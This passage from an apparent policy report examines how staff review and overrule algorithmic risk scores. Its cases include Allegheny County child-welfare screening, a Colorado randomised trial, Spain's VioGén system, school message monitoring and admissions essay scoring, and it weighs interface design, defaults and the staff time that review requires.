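Staff responded well to scores that were too low. Among families who should have had the mandatory label (now the high-risk label), screeners investigated about the same share whatever the screen showed, even when the score was more than 12 points too low. Later events supported these decisions. The county later provided services to more than half of the investigated families whose score of 11 to 15 was too low, compared with 15% of other families with scores in that range.

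They did less well with scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the cases that the tool wrongly marked as mandatory, compared with about 45% of all referrals. Some of those families probably had correct scores just below the cutoff and may have needed a visit anyway. But to overrule a wrong high score, staff also had to go against a default and persuade a supervisor. They faced neither obstacle with a wrong low score, because the low-risk default did not exist yet.

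De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff could tell faulty scores from sound ones mainly because they had other sources of information. The fault affected the model's inputs, but the correct records were still in the database, and screeners also had the caller's account. Many had learned to read those records before the tool existed. The tool gave no reasons for its scores. Listing reasons might have exposed the missing history, or it might have led screeners to think they didn't need to check the records themselves.

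The screeners may have paid little attention to the score and judged each family from the records, rather than catching errors in the score. That would produce the same pattern, because those records also determined the correct score. The study also measures staff against the correct score, which can be wrong about a child. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that the screeners compensated for the software fault family by family without knowing about it. A deployer therefore can't count on good reviewers to report a technical failure.

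### Experience and doubts among the screeners

If staff coped with the fault because they had trained before the tool arrived, newer staff should have done worse. Cheng and Chouldechova compared senior screeners, who had each handled at least 300 referrals before the launch and 300 after it, with junior screeners, who had only worked with the tool. Senior screeners investigated far more often, even when the score and case details were similar, and junior screeners' decisions followed the score more closely.

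However, there was no evidence that experience affected how well screeners compensated for wrong scores. Junior screeners had the same records and callers as senior ones, and they worked in an office full of people who knew how to do the job without the tool. The result is reassuring about new staff in such an office, but it is weak evidence for how they would do in an agency where everyone who remembers working without the tool has left. Turnover in child protection is high, so agencies could reach that point.

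Staff can evidently overrule a tool hundreds of times and still feel that it is hard to do. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services summarises a 2022 interview study by Kawakami and colleagues, in which screeners did not know what data the tool used or how it weighted them. Some reran it with slightly different details to see what changed. Some felt pressure to follow its recommendations, or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing. They also felt that managers discounted their feedback.

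### Racial gaps, with and without discretion

People who want staff to have discretion and people who want to limit it can both cite Allegheny's figures on race. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compares screeners' decisions with what would have happened if the county had investigated every child with a high score. The table gives investigation rates for referrals in which staff had a choice.

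| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

Relying on the tool alone would have led to investigations of many more children in both groups, which makes a wide absolute gap more likely. But the relative gap would also have been wider, with Black children 36% more likely than white children to be investigated under the tool alone, compared with 16% when staff used it.

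Stapleton and colleagues published these figures in a correction after the county sent them better data. They had first reported that the tool alone would have been 4.5 percentage points more accurate than staff. With the new data it was 2 points less accurate, and they no longer draw a conclusion about which is better. The correction is therefore the version to cite on accuracy.

Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the tool-only comparison is theoretical, since nobody designed the tool to work without people. They compared almost 80,000 referrals from 2010 to 2019, before and after the launch. Before it, referrals involving Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation. Afterwards, the gap narrowed by 3.3 points overall and by 6 points, or 65%, among referrals with the highest scores. The high-risk default seems responsible for much of this. Differences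 between individual screeners also shrank, as those with the widest gaps moved closer to their colleagues.

The first study compares decisions by staff who have the score with the score alone, and it credits staff with narrowing the gap. The second compares those decisions with ones made by staff who have no score, and it credits the score with narrowing the gap. Both can be right, so a county that removed either the score or the staff review might see a wider gap.

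The second study also has weaknesses. Across all scores, the gap fell sharply in the year of the launch and then grew again, although the improvement among high-scoring families lasted. Two of the three researchers built the tool and still work with the county, which they disclose. The county quotes a 2023 draft, which estimated that the gap among the highest-risk referrals fell by 83% and the gap in removals by 73%. The peer-reviewed article lowers those estimates to 65% and 48%.

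The evaluation commissioned by the county, by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, suggested that decisions became more accurate overall, especially for white children, but it covered only 17 months and had limited power to detect effects. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that staff dismissed fewer referrals about children whom a court then removed from home within six months. Such cases fell from 1.5% to 1.2% of referrals for white children and from 3.0% to 2.7% for Black children. This is encouraging, but these percentages will fall almost automatically when an agency investigates more high-scoring families, because a family under investigation no longer counts as dismissed.

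### A trial in which staff used the score without obeying it

The strongest evidence on outcomes is the randomised trial in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025). The trial covered 4,681 children and ran from November 2020 to March 2022 in a large Colorado county, which Allegheny's paper identifies as Larimer.

Every weekday morning, teams of about five social workers went through the new referrals. They read out each allegation, looked up the family's history and discussed what to do until they all agreed. For randomly chosen families, a team member could also open a score from 1 to 20, similar to Allegheny's. The same screen showed no score for the other families. A family that was reported again stayed in the same group. The teams recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

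The score came from past records and took no account of the new allegation. Trainers used examples to explain that a clear allegation of sexual abuse must be investigated, however low the score, even if the child has no history. They also explained that a long history and a high score should not lead to an investigation if the new allegation, even if true, would not amount to abuse or neglect.

Grimon and Mills then followed the children through statewide hospital records. They combined six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment into a harm index. The table shows the index and four of its components.

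| Hospital outcome | Change when staff could see the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Harm index | Down 0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Admissions with an injury | Down 21% | 0.068 |
| High-priority admissions | Down 13% | 0.112 |
| Visits related to substance abuse or exposure | Down 44% | 0.063 |
| Visits with a confirmed maltreatment code | Down 16% | 0.585 |

All the changes are in the same direction, but none is statistically significant individually, and the index combining them only just is. The researchers chose the index's six components in advance but not the method of combining them. They detected no change in repeat referrals or removals, although the trial was too small to detect even a fairly large change in removals. The result is promising, but a second trial could easily show a smaller effect.

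The teams investigated different children when they had the score, but the share they investigated stayed at about 30%. They did not investigate high-scoring children more often, so someone looking only at the override rate would have concluded that the tool made no difference. Children they dismissed with the score available had less harm afterwards than those they dismissed without it. Among children they investigated, the share found to have an injury rose by five percentage points, from a base of 6%. The difference in later harm was especially large for dismissed children with the maximum score of 20. Their later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the teams did not have the score, and only 0.1 above when they did.

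Grimon and Mills think the score saved staff from having to piece together a family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed. The teams' notes offer some support for this. Teams that had the score mentioned siblings or custody somewhat more often, and used more words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". The benefits were also concentrated in complicated cases, including those where staff expressed uncertainty in their notes. However, the researchers cannot rule out that any number on the screen would have reminded staff to think about family history.

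State law would not have allowed a trial in which the tool alone decided, so Grimon and Mills estimated whether children would have done better that way. They imagined the county investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores, and made assumptions that favoured the tool. Staff who had the score did slightly better than this rule, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The abstract's statement that people and the algorithm together "would outperform" automation is therefore too strong for the health results. The fairness results support it better, because the rule would have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm.

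The findings about Black children need particular caution. Among children with below-median scores, Black children were 60 percentage points more likely than others to face an investigation when staff could not see the score. The gap nearly disappeared when staff could see it. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23. Earlier versions of the paper also reported a highly significant reduction in health disparities between groups. Grimon and Mills have since traced that result to a software error, and the reductions are no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

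Haim and Vaithianathan's *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (2026) found much less influence in another large county in the western US. Because of a technical limitation, screening teams there could see a similar score in the morning but not in the afternoon. Across about 130,000 observations, access to the score led teams to investigate fewer low-risk referrals and to choose a less intrusive kind of investigation more often. It did not affect higher-risk referrals, and the effects faded over time. A deployer that measures a tool's influence in the first few months may therefore be measuring a novelty effect that will fade.

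### The critics and the county's reply

In a 2023 audit of the Allegheny tool, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group argued that design choices that look technical are policy choices. For example, the tool gives a whole household the score of its highest-scoring child, which makes a high score more likely for a large family. The model also uses records from the jail, the juvenile courts and public behavioural health services, but not records of treatment that families pay for privately. People cannot erase the records it uses, so a parent's trouble from years ago may keep raising the family's score.

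Good reviewers only partly solve this problem. A supervisor can dismiss a high-risk referral, but the county still starts with a presumption that it should investigate that family, which it does not apply to other families.

The county's paper summarises seven discussion groups that Stapleton and colleagues held with 35 people, including parents, lawyers and social workers. Participants thought that such tools extended surveillance, repeated existing racism and used money that would do more good if it went to families.

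Allegheny County Department of Human Services replies that these concerns "did not appear justified", and notes that participants had not seen the evidence on racial gaps. It adds that the usual alternative, a checklist used in most states, is worse. In California, 75% of the children a similar model placed in its top 7% for risk later entered foster care, compared with 50% of an equally large group chosen with the checklist. An ethics review commissioned by the county also approved the tool, mainly because it was more accurate than earlier methods.

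The reply is reasonable as a defence of the model against a checklist. It does not address the complaint about money, or the parents' wish for a say in how the county uses such tools, which no study of accuracy could settle. The evidence on racial gaps concerns the tool as staff used it, so the county can fairly cite it to support its process, but not to support following the score more closely.

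### Spanish police and the 95% figure

In VioGén, a system run by Spain's interior ministry since 2007, police officers who disagree with a risk rating can raise it but not lower it. When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, an officer fills in a questionnaire about the violence, any threats or weapons, and her circumstances. The software then rates her risk of further violence on a scale that, until recently, had five levels. The rating determines how much protection the police provide.

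The 95% figure comes from a 2022 audit by Eticas, a Spanish foundation that examines algorithms. Eticas had no access to the system's internal data and relied on public documents and interviews, including with women who had been through the process. The audit is good evidence that officers rarely changed the ratings, but it cannot show how many of the ratings they kept were wrong.

The New York Times reported in 2024 that, in a judicial review of 98 killings, VioGén had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. The figure covers only women who were killed. Most women in the system get low ratings and killings are rare, so even a good tool would give low ratings to some women who are later killed. These cases still show why it matters whether officers use their power to raise a rating.

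In January 2025 the ministry introduced a revised version, VioGén 2, and removed the lowest level, which had meant the police saw no particular risk. Every open case now starts with at least a low rating. This protects some women without relying on an officer to overrule the score.

### Why the power to overrule worked better in some places

| | Allegheny County | Colorado trial | VioGén before 2025 |
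|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the rating | County records | Mainly child-welfare records | An officer's answers to a questionnaire |
| What else staff had | The allegation and the original records | The allegation, the original records and colleagues' views | Largely the account behind the answers |
| Default | Investigation for the highest scores; later, dismissal for some low ones | None | The software's rating |
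| What staff did | Dismissed about a third of cases marked mandatory (2016–17) | Investigated high and low scorers at similar rates | Kept about 95% of ratings |

The most important difference is probably whether staff have information that the tool lacks. An Allegheny screener hears about this week's incident, while the score reflects the family's past. A Spanish officer supplies the tool's information, so even a careful officer can be expected to agree with it. Both can also be wrong for the same reason. If a frightened woman leaves out a threat, the officer doesn't hear about it and the software can't take it into account. The hiring experiments were similar in that participants had little beyond the CV to set against a recommendation. The Allegheny paper cites a Colorado study by Fitzpatrick and colleagues in which staff relied less on the score when they had better information from other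 sources.

Staff can use what they know when they have enough time. An Allegheny screener spends an average of 25 to 35 minutes on a referral, from collecting the information to completing the report. The Colorado teams made about three-quarters of their decisions in less than 15 minutes, but they divided the work of looking things up. A single officer taking a statement at night has neither the time nor colleagues to share the work.

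Local knowledge is harder to measure. The Colorado teams drew on what members remembered from earlier investigations, and Allegheny's senior screeners had learned the work before the tool was introduced. But there was no detectable difference between junior and senior screeners in how well they compensated for the wrong scores, so access to the records may matter more than years in the job.

Defaults affect how much effort it takes to disagree with a score. The Colorado teams had no pre-selected answer to undo, and their decisions barely followed the score. In Allegheny, where the default was to investigate, the share of the highest-risk cases that staff investigated rose from 58% to 71% after the launch. The increase is good when the score is right, and the research on racial gaps suggests that the default helped there, but it also pushes staff to investigate families whose scores are wrong.

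Fear of blame also affects which scores staff overrule. Allegheny's screeners normally learn what happened to a family only in the rare cases where a child dies or nearly dies, so they don't hear about needless investigations. This gives them good reason to overrule a low score and little reason to overrule a high one, which is roughly what they did during the fault. Police officers in Spain may have different incentives. An officer who leaves a low rating in place can blame the software if the woman is later attacked, while raising the rating commits the police to protection that a busy station has to staff.

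## Setting up the review so that the reviewer can disagree

Child-protection staff found it easier to overrule a score when they had other information to compare it with and no pre-selected answer to change. An organisation can plan for both conditions. University admissions is a useful example because the admissions office usually controls the application form, what the reader sees on screen and the timetable.

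The most practical official guide is *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority that fined Uber. It consists mostly of questions for the people who design a review, grouped under people, technology and design, process, and governance. The authority consulted on a draft with the same groups in March 2025 and announced the final version that July in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025).

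### Judging before or after seeing the score

People who see a number before making a judgement tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Asking reviewers to record their own answer first is meant to prevent this. It is one of several "cognitive forcing functions", steps that interrupt a quick judgement and make people think a case through. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and pauses before a diagnosis.

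Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photos of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested a replacement and explained it, but in a quarter of the photos it missed the right ingredient. Some participants saw the advice at once, while others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it. The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient.

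| Advice | All questions | Questions the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 49% |
| Shown at once, with an explanation | 56% | 8% |
| Shown after a forcing step, with an explanation | 57% | 27% |

The forcing steps more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people who had no AI still did much better on those questions. Overall accuracy barely changed, which suggests that the forcing steps also led people to reject some good advice. Answering first did not work detectably better than waiting or clicking a button, so the experiment is better evidence for slowing people down than for having them answer first.

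In a study of 19 veterinary radiologists, *Who Goes First?* (2022) tested whether the timing of AI advice affects decisions. Those who had to record a provisional decision before seeing the advice were less likely to agree with it, whether or not it was right, and took no longer over the task. This suggests that deciding first helps most when the tool is often wrong.

There is less evidence on language models. In the hiring experiment with GPT-4o described earlier, people recorded their own scores first and still moved towards the model's. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes hiding a language model's answer until an accountant has recorded an estimate, the evidence for it and a confidence level. The paper does not settle whether this reduces harmful reliance on the model or makes accountants more likely to stick to their own mistakes.

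Recording a first judgement is still worthwhile for an admissions office, because it shows how much the tool changes each reader's judgement. But someone has to read the file properly before scoring it, and a reader in a hurry can enter 7 for every essay and wait for the model's score.

### Virginia Tech's separate scores

Virginia Tech brings in another person when the reader's score and the model's differ by more than two points out of 12. A team led by Louis Hickman, a psychologist who studies machine learning in the workplace, developed the model and, according to Virginia Tech, tested it for accuracy and fairness. Several colleges have asked about the design but fear a backlash, the university's head of enrolment told Fortune.

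Virginia Tech does not say in its announcement or FAQs whether readers can see the model's score before they enter their own. If they can, anchoring would pull their scores towards the model's, so fewer essays would reach a second person and the drop in disagreements would look like an improvement.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studied a very similar process, in which a person and an AI judge a case separately and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. It compared this with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. The study combined more than 41,000 existing judgements from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos, rather than running a new trial.

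Separate judgements were more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall. The gain came entirely from cases where the AI was right. The table shows how often each process reached the correct answer after the first person and the AI disagreed.

| | A second person breaks the tie | The first person sees the advice and decides |
|---|---|---|
| The AI was right | 71% | 34% |
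| The AI was wrong | 47% | 80% |

People who had already formed a view usually kept it, which protected them when the AI was wrong but led to mistakes when it was right. The AI was right 77% of the time, so the tiebreaker did better overall. The second row, where the tiebreaker did much worse, is more relevant to a university that mainly wants protection from the model's errors.

If the reader, the model and the second reader are each right about 80% of yes-or-no cases, and their mistakes are unrelated, the first two are both right in 64% of cases. They disagree in another 32%, and the second reader settles four-fifths of those correctly, which brings the total to 89.6%. In the remaining 4%, the reader and the model are both wrong, so they agree and nobody checks the case again. That share grows if they tend to make the same kinds of mistake, which could well happen at Virginia Tech if the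 model was trained on earlier readers' scores.

Two people can outvote a model on a yes-or-no question, but scores of 9, 6 and 8 on a 12-point scale have no majority, so the office needs a rule for combining them. Small gaps can also add up. If the two-point rule applies to each of the four essays separately, as the university's description suggests, a reader and the model could differ by eight points out of 48 without triggering a second reading.

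Accuracy also depends on who breaks the tie. Berger and colleagues estimate that pairing a weak first reader with a strong second reader raised accuracy by 17 points compared with giving the first reader AI advice. Pairing with a weak second reader did slightly worse than AI advice. An office with one outstanding reader should probably give that person the disputed essays.

### Summaries and the material behind them

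Other tools summarise an application or highlight passages before anyone reads it. This can save far more time than Virginia Tech's method, which still needs a person to read every essay. But the reader starts with what the model selected as important, and has no score to disagree with.

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested how much the position of a summary matters. They asked 278 US adults to consider buying four products for a friend, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants read the seller's description, then an AI summary of customer reviews and four actual reviews, with either the summary or the reviews first. After each step they rated the product on a five-point scale. The researchers had edited real Amazon summaries to make positive and negative versions, so the summary sometimes contradicted the reviews.

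A summary that came before the reviews moved ratings about 0.9 of a point towards its message, while one that came after them moved ratings about 0.4. The reviews had a similar effect whether they came before or after the summary. Participants said the reviews were more helpful than the summary, even when the summary had influenced them more.

The study estimates that a negative summary that came first lowered ratings by about 1.5 points, while a positive one raised them by only about 0.3. Part of this difference may be because the seller's description had already raised ratings, leaving little room for a further increase.

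The participants had no professional training, and choosing a dog leash is very different from choosing a student. Still, the result supports showing a summary after the essay, or hiding it until the reader asks for it. When the summary and the reviews conflicted, people sided more with the reviews, so reading the original can correct a bad summary. However, an office usually buys a summariser so that its staff can skip the original.

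*DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes a compromise for document review in general. The software hides its evaluation until the reviewer has finished their own, then shows the two side by side. For each criterion, it gives a reason and an excerpt from the document. A reviewer can check an excerpt in seconds, but would have to read the whole essay to notice that the model had left out, for example, a sentence about caring for a sick parent.

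The source material should also include information the tool never had. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens asks in its draft whether reviewers have more information than the algorithm, and whether they can correct or add to its data. It gives the example of software that may draw the wrong conclusion from an empty address field when the person's address is protected. Similarly, an admissions reader might know that a grade is missing because the applicant spent a term in hospital. The authority also warns against showing reviewers too much, since a tool may use thousands of data points, more than anyone could take in.

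### Admissions officers who saw different scores

In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) report an experiment on how admissions officers respond to a score. Officers at a highly selective US university reviewed 19,545 applications during its 2022 admissions cycle. Each application came with a score from 1 to 10 that estimated, from the university's past decisions, how likely it was to admit the applicant.

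The researchers had built two models of similar accuracy, one trained on a single year of applications and the other on two. The models gave different scores to 73% of applicants. For each application, the researchers randomly selected which model's score the officers saw. This let them test the effect of a better or worse score without knowingly giving anyone a score from an inferior model.

Where the models disagreed, the officers' admission rate was 0.42 percentage points higher for applicants shown with the higher score, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the hiring experiment, by contrast, people nearly always followed severely biased advice. Lee and colleagues calculate that the true effect on admissions is unlikely to be much above one percentage point. But the university admitted only about 4% of these applicants, so a one-point increase, which the study can't rule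 out, would improve an applicant's chances by about a quarter.

The university had set up the review so that officers could easily disagree with the score. It described the score as a rough signal for directing attention and used no threshold to advance or eliminate anyone. Officers also had recommendation letters, which the models did not have. Any of these features could explain the result, but the experiment did not vary them. The officers may also have ignored the score, in which case their judgments were independent of the tool but it helped them little.

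No published experiment appears to have shown admissions readers an AI summary, or compared readers who see a score with readers who don't. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) had five admissions staff rate 100 essays, half of them written by AI, but it tested whether they could recognise AI writing, not how they respond to a model's advice.

### One overall score or several

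A single number is so quick to read and easy to sort by that a reviewer can accept it without much thought. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests in its draft that separate labels such as "risk of theft" and "risk of vandalism" make a reviewer think more than a general risk score does. In admissions, the equivalent would be separate ratings for an applicant's writing and for evidence of independent study.

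The experimental support for separate ratings is weak. In the Austrian dashboard study described earlier, they did not lead to more checking or better choices. Separate ratings can also look like several independent opinions when one model produced them all from the same overall assessment of an essay. They are most useful when a reader can compare each one with a particular part of the file.

A precise number can also be hard to argue with. The authority gives the example of a recruiter who leaves an interview doubting a candidate's leadership, then sees that software has scored it 9 based on the cover letter. The recruiter may have better evidence but finds it harder to put into words. Colour has a similar effect, since a red score leads the reviewer to expect a problem before looking at the case.

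Scores can change what people value as well as what they believe. Lee and colleagues cite laboratory work by Green and Chen in which risk scores changed how much weight people gave to risk compared with other considerations. If an office adds a score for essays, essays may start to count for more even though nobody decided that they should.

### Whether an answer is already selected

A pre-selected answer saves time on clear cases and makes staff more consistent. Allegheny County's high-risk default seems to have had that benefit, but it probably also made wrongly high scores harder for staff to reject.

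Setting a default doesn't remove prejudice from decisions to override it. Lee and colleagues describe Albright's study of a Kentucky bail reform that used risk scores to set a recommended default. Judges overrode the default in favour of harsher terms more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. The same paper cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate.

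None of this evidence comes from admissions, but leaving the decision field blank adds only a click or two to a reader's work. The worst default would be "reject" for low scores, because the reader could confirm it without opening the file. An office that already uses a default can compare applicants one point either side of the score at which it appears. Their applications should be similar, so a sharp jump in rejections would probably be due to the default.

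### Explanations that inform and explanations that persuade

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides remedies for overreliance into two main groups: getting people to weigh the evidence themselves, and helping them understand how reliable the tool is. In theory, explanations belong to the second group, but in practice people may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the tool is competent.

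In the meal experiment, people who saw advice and an explanation together found the right ingredient only 8% of the time when the AI was wrong. All the advice came with an explanation, so the experiment can't show how much the explanation contributed to the errors.

A study of melanoma diagnosis tested AI advice with and without explanations. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) reanalysed the study and found that advice alone raised clinicians' accuracy by 8.4 percentage points, while advice with explanations raised it by 7.1. Clinicians were no more accurate than the AI working alone in either case. Berger and colleagues also compared separate judgements with 16 versions of explained advice. Separate judgements were more accurate in 11 comparisons and less accurate in three. All three involved spotting fake hotel reviews, a task at which people working alone were barely better than chance.

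Language models make the problem harder because they can write a fluent reason for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites work by Si and colleagues in which ChatGPT's explanations lowered people's accuracy when its answer was wrong.

The most useful explanations therefore give the reader something to check. For example, a quotation about running a food bank lets the reader decide whether that is leadership, whereas the reader has to take "shows strong leadership" on trust. Another approach, "evaluative AI", gives evidence for and against each option without recommending one. The reader then has no recommendation to simply accept, but the evidence takes longer to read.

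### Effort and blame

In many systems, reviewers can agree with one click but must fill in a form or find a supervisor to disagree. The extra work deters justified overrides as well as careless ones, and tired reviewers will tend to agree. The argument for a form is that it might make reviewers reconsider a poor override. In Hoffman, Kahn and Li's study, the managers who most often overruled a job test tended to hire people who left sooner.

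The simplest remedy is to require the same thing whether the reviewer agrees or disagrees with the AI, such as a decision and one sentence about the file to support it. The meal experiment is the nearest test of this, because its forcing steps added effort before participants knew whether they would agree. When the advice was wrong, participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. An office that chooses between two screens by asking staff which they prefer could therefore easily pick the worse one.

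Buçinca and colleagues also found that the benefits varied with how much participants said they enjoyed demanding mental work. When the AI was wrong, the forcing steps helped everyone to find the right ingredient, but only people who enjoyed such work became significantly better at the full task, which included choosing the best replacement.

Fear of blame can deter reviewers from overriding a recommendation even when the screen makes it easy. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes how Polish job centres used an algorithm to profile unemployed people. According to the staff handbook, the system recorded every change. One adviser recalled a trainer warning them not to correct profiles, because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. Staff rarely went against the algorithm. This evidence comes from research with the staff, not an experiment, so it can't separate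 fear from other reasons for leaving the profiles unchanged.

The authority advises organisations to check the quality of reviewers' decisions without punishing honest mistakes. The ICO wants employers to record every override, but a log that contains only overrides singles out reviewers who disagree. If the office also records the reasons for agreeing and checks both kinds of decision, reviewers have less to fear from disagreeing.

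A reviewer's authority also depends on knowing how to correct a mistake. In another of the Dutch examples, a manager receives an alert about an underperforming employee and sees at once that it names the wrong person, but nobody has explained how to change the record.

### The Dutch questions in an admissions office

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens guidance can serve as a checklist for a first inspection, although the authority says it is not one, because not every question suits every process. The authority advises designers to work through cases beside a reviewer and see what is on the screen. The table adapts some of the guidance's questions to admissions and adds signs of a bad answer.

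| Question | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Do readers ever judge an application without the tool? | Their first scores are nearly all the same number |
| Can they see and correct the original material? | Their reasons repeat the summary's wording, or the log shows that they never opened the essay |
| Does one number stand for several qualities? | Readers treat very different applicants with the same total alike |
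| Does the screen push them towards an answer? | Rejections jump at the score where a red label or a default appears |
| Can they recognise when the output is likely to be wrong? | They can repeat the tool's explanation but can't name a kind of application it handles badly |
| Is there a daily minimum number of cases? | Overrides become rarer as the deadline approaches |
| What happens to someone who disagrees? | Readers tell colleagues that a score is wrong but record that they agree |

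The authority does not set a minimum time per case, because the right amount depends on the decision. A university has to work out how much time reviewers need from its own files and staff.

### Four readers and 6,000 applications

Suppose a university has 6,000 applications, four readers who can each read for six hours a day, and ten working days before decisions are due. The readers have 14,400 minutes in total, or 2.4 minutes per application. If a proper reading takes 12 minutes, they can read 1,200 applications, or 20%, with each reader completing 30 a day.

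The table shows what different arrangements would need. The row with a model assumes that the reader and the model disagree between 22% and 49% of the time, as people and AI did in Berger and colleagues' datasets. Virginia Tech's rate could be quite different.

| Arrangement | Human reading per applicant | Readers needed for ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Skim every file | 2.4 minutes | 4 |
| Read one file in five | 12 minutes for 1,200; none for 4,800 | 4 |
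| Glance at every file, then read some properly | 1 minute for all; 12 more for 700 | 4 |
| Read every file once | 12 minutes | 20 |
| Read every file once, compare with a model's score and reread if they disagree | 12 minutes, or 24 after a disagreement | 25 to 30 |
| Read every file twice | 24 minutes | 40 |

A process like Virginia Tech's would take between a quarter and two-fifths less labour than having two people read every file. That saving would not be enough for this university, which doesn't have the staff time for even one full reading of each file.

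Reviewers who skim every file have 2.4 minutes for each, about enough to read a summary and look at the grades. This looks fair because everyone gets the same attention, but the reviewers will struggle to find grounds for disagreeing with a score, even if the screen is perfect. Reading one file in five instead gives 1,200 people a real review. If the university then rejects the other 4,800 on their scores, those rejections are solely automated decisions, with the legal and contractual consequences described earlier.

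The one-minute glance might catch a missing transcript or an obviously misread grade, but it takes up time that could be used for 500 full readings. The safeguards described above take much less time. Spending an extra 30 seconds on each file to record a reason would reduce the number of full readings from 1,200 to 1,152.

A model could also sort the files without deciding any of them. *Evaluating a Learned Admission-Prediction Model as a Replacement for Standardized Tests* (2023) proposes using predictions to organise a large applicant pool so that officers have more time for careful reading. Because the total review time is fixed at 14,400 minutes, this helps only if officers spend less time on some files and use it for others, such as those of borderline applicants.

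The university can also give its readers more time or less to read. The same four readers could read every file properly in 50 working days. Alternatively, the university could publish a minimum grade requirement and apply it as a fixed rule, which involves no judgement of the individual, or it could shorten the application form. If it did both, and this left 3,600 applications that each took four minutes to read, the four readers could read all of them in full within the ten days. However, the university would know less about each applicant, and nobody would read the application of a strong candidate with one bad grade.

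If it can do none of these things, it has to decide which 1,200 applicants get a reader.

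## Deciding which cases go to staff, and to whom

A university with time to read 1,200 of its 6,000 applications needs a rule for choosing which ones. A school that monitors pupils' messages needs one too. Almost all of its cases are harmless, but a few can't wait until morning. The rule can send staff too few cases or too many. A well-chosen case can still be mishandled if it goes to someone who doesn't know what to do with it or who never receives a later correction.

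### Five ways to choose cases

Organisations use five main rules, often several at once.

| Rule | What staff receive | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Score threshold | Every case on one side of a cutoff | Serious cases with misleading scores |
| The model's own uncertainty | Cases where the model has little confidence in its answer | Confident mistakes |
| Mandatory category | Every case of a certain kind, such as any disclosure of abuse, whatever its score | Cases that the tool fails to recognise as that kind |
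| Disagreement | Cases where two assessors reach different results, as under Virginia Tech's two-point rule | Mistakes that both assessors make |
| Random sample | A fixed share of the cases that the tool would have passed | Most mistakes, especially if they are rare |

A tool can have more than one threshold. In November 2023, the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, introduced software from the US company Gaggle that scans what students write, send and store on school accounts. Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students’ computer use has ‘inundated’ district* describes its three levels. The software recorded minor offences such as swearing but sent no alert. For "questionable content", it sent a non-urgent alert to the school's administrators. Signs of suicide, violence or another serious problem led to an immediate phone call, text and email.

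Routing by uncertainty sends different cases to staff. If a model gives three applicants a 95%, 5% and 50% chance of success, it decides the first two alone and sends the third to staff. This works only if the model gives uncertain scores to the cases it is likely to get wrong. An essay in a style missing from its training data may get a confident low score.

Mandatory categories suit cases that are too serious to leave to a score. The danger is that the category also determines what happens next. A 2023 Tennessee law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) describes a 13-year-old girl there whose friends had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When one of them asked about her plans for Thursday, she replied with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle's software flagged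 the message, and police arrested her that morning. Her mother says the girl spent the night in a cell. Gaggle's chief executive said the school had not used the software as intended.

A school can require a person to look at every apparent threat without requiring that person to call the police. If the law requires that call, as Tennessee's may have done here, the reviewer can do little more than forward the alert.

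### When a model should leave a case to a person

Since at least 2018, computer scientists have been working on models that learn which cases to leave to a person, an approach called learning to defer. It goes further than routing by uncertainty because the model must also estimate how well the person would do. If a case is as hard for the reviewer as for the model, passing it on takes staff time without improving the decision.

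The basic rule compares costs. A case should go to a person when:

expected cost of the model's error > expected cost of the person's error + cost of the review

Suppose a school considers missing a real concern to be as bad as losing 100 hours of staff time, and a tool estimates that a message has a 1% chance of being one. Dismissing the message has an expected loss of one hour. If a reviewer takes ten minutes to read it and overlooks one real concern in ten, the expected loss falls to 16 minutes, made up of ten for reading and six for the chance of missing a real concern. The message should therefore go to staff. With the same figures, review is worthwhile for any message with more than about a 0.19% chance of being real, or one in 540. Any threshold implies a trade-off between staff time and a child's safety, even though many people would refuse to make one.

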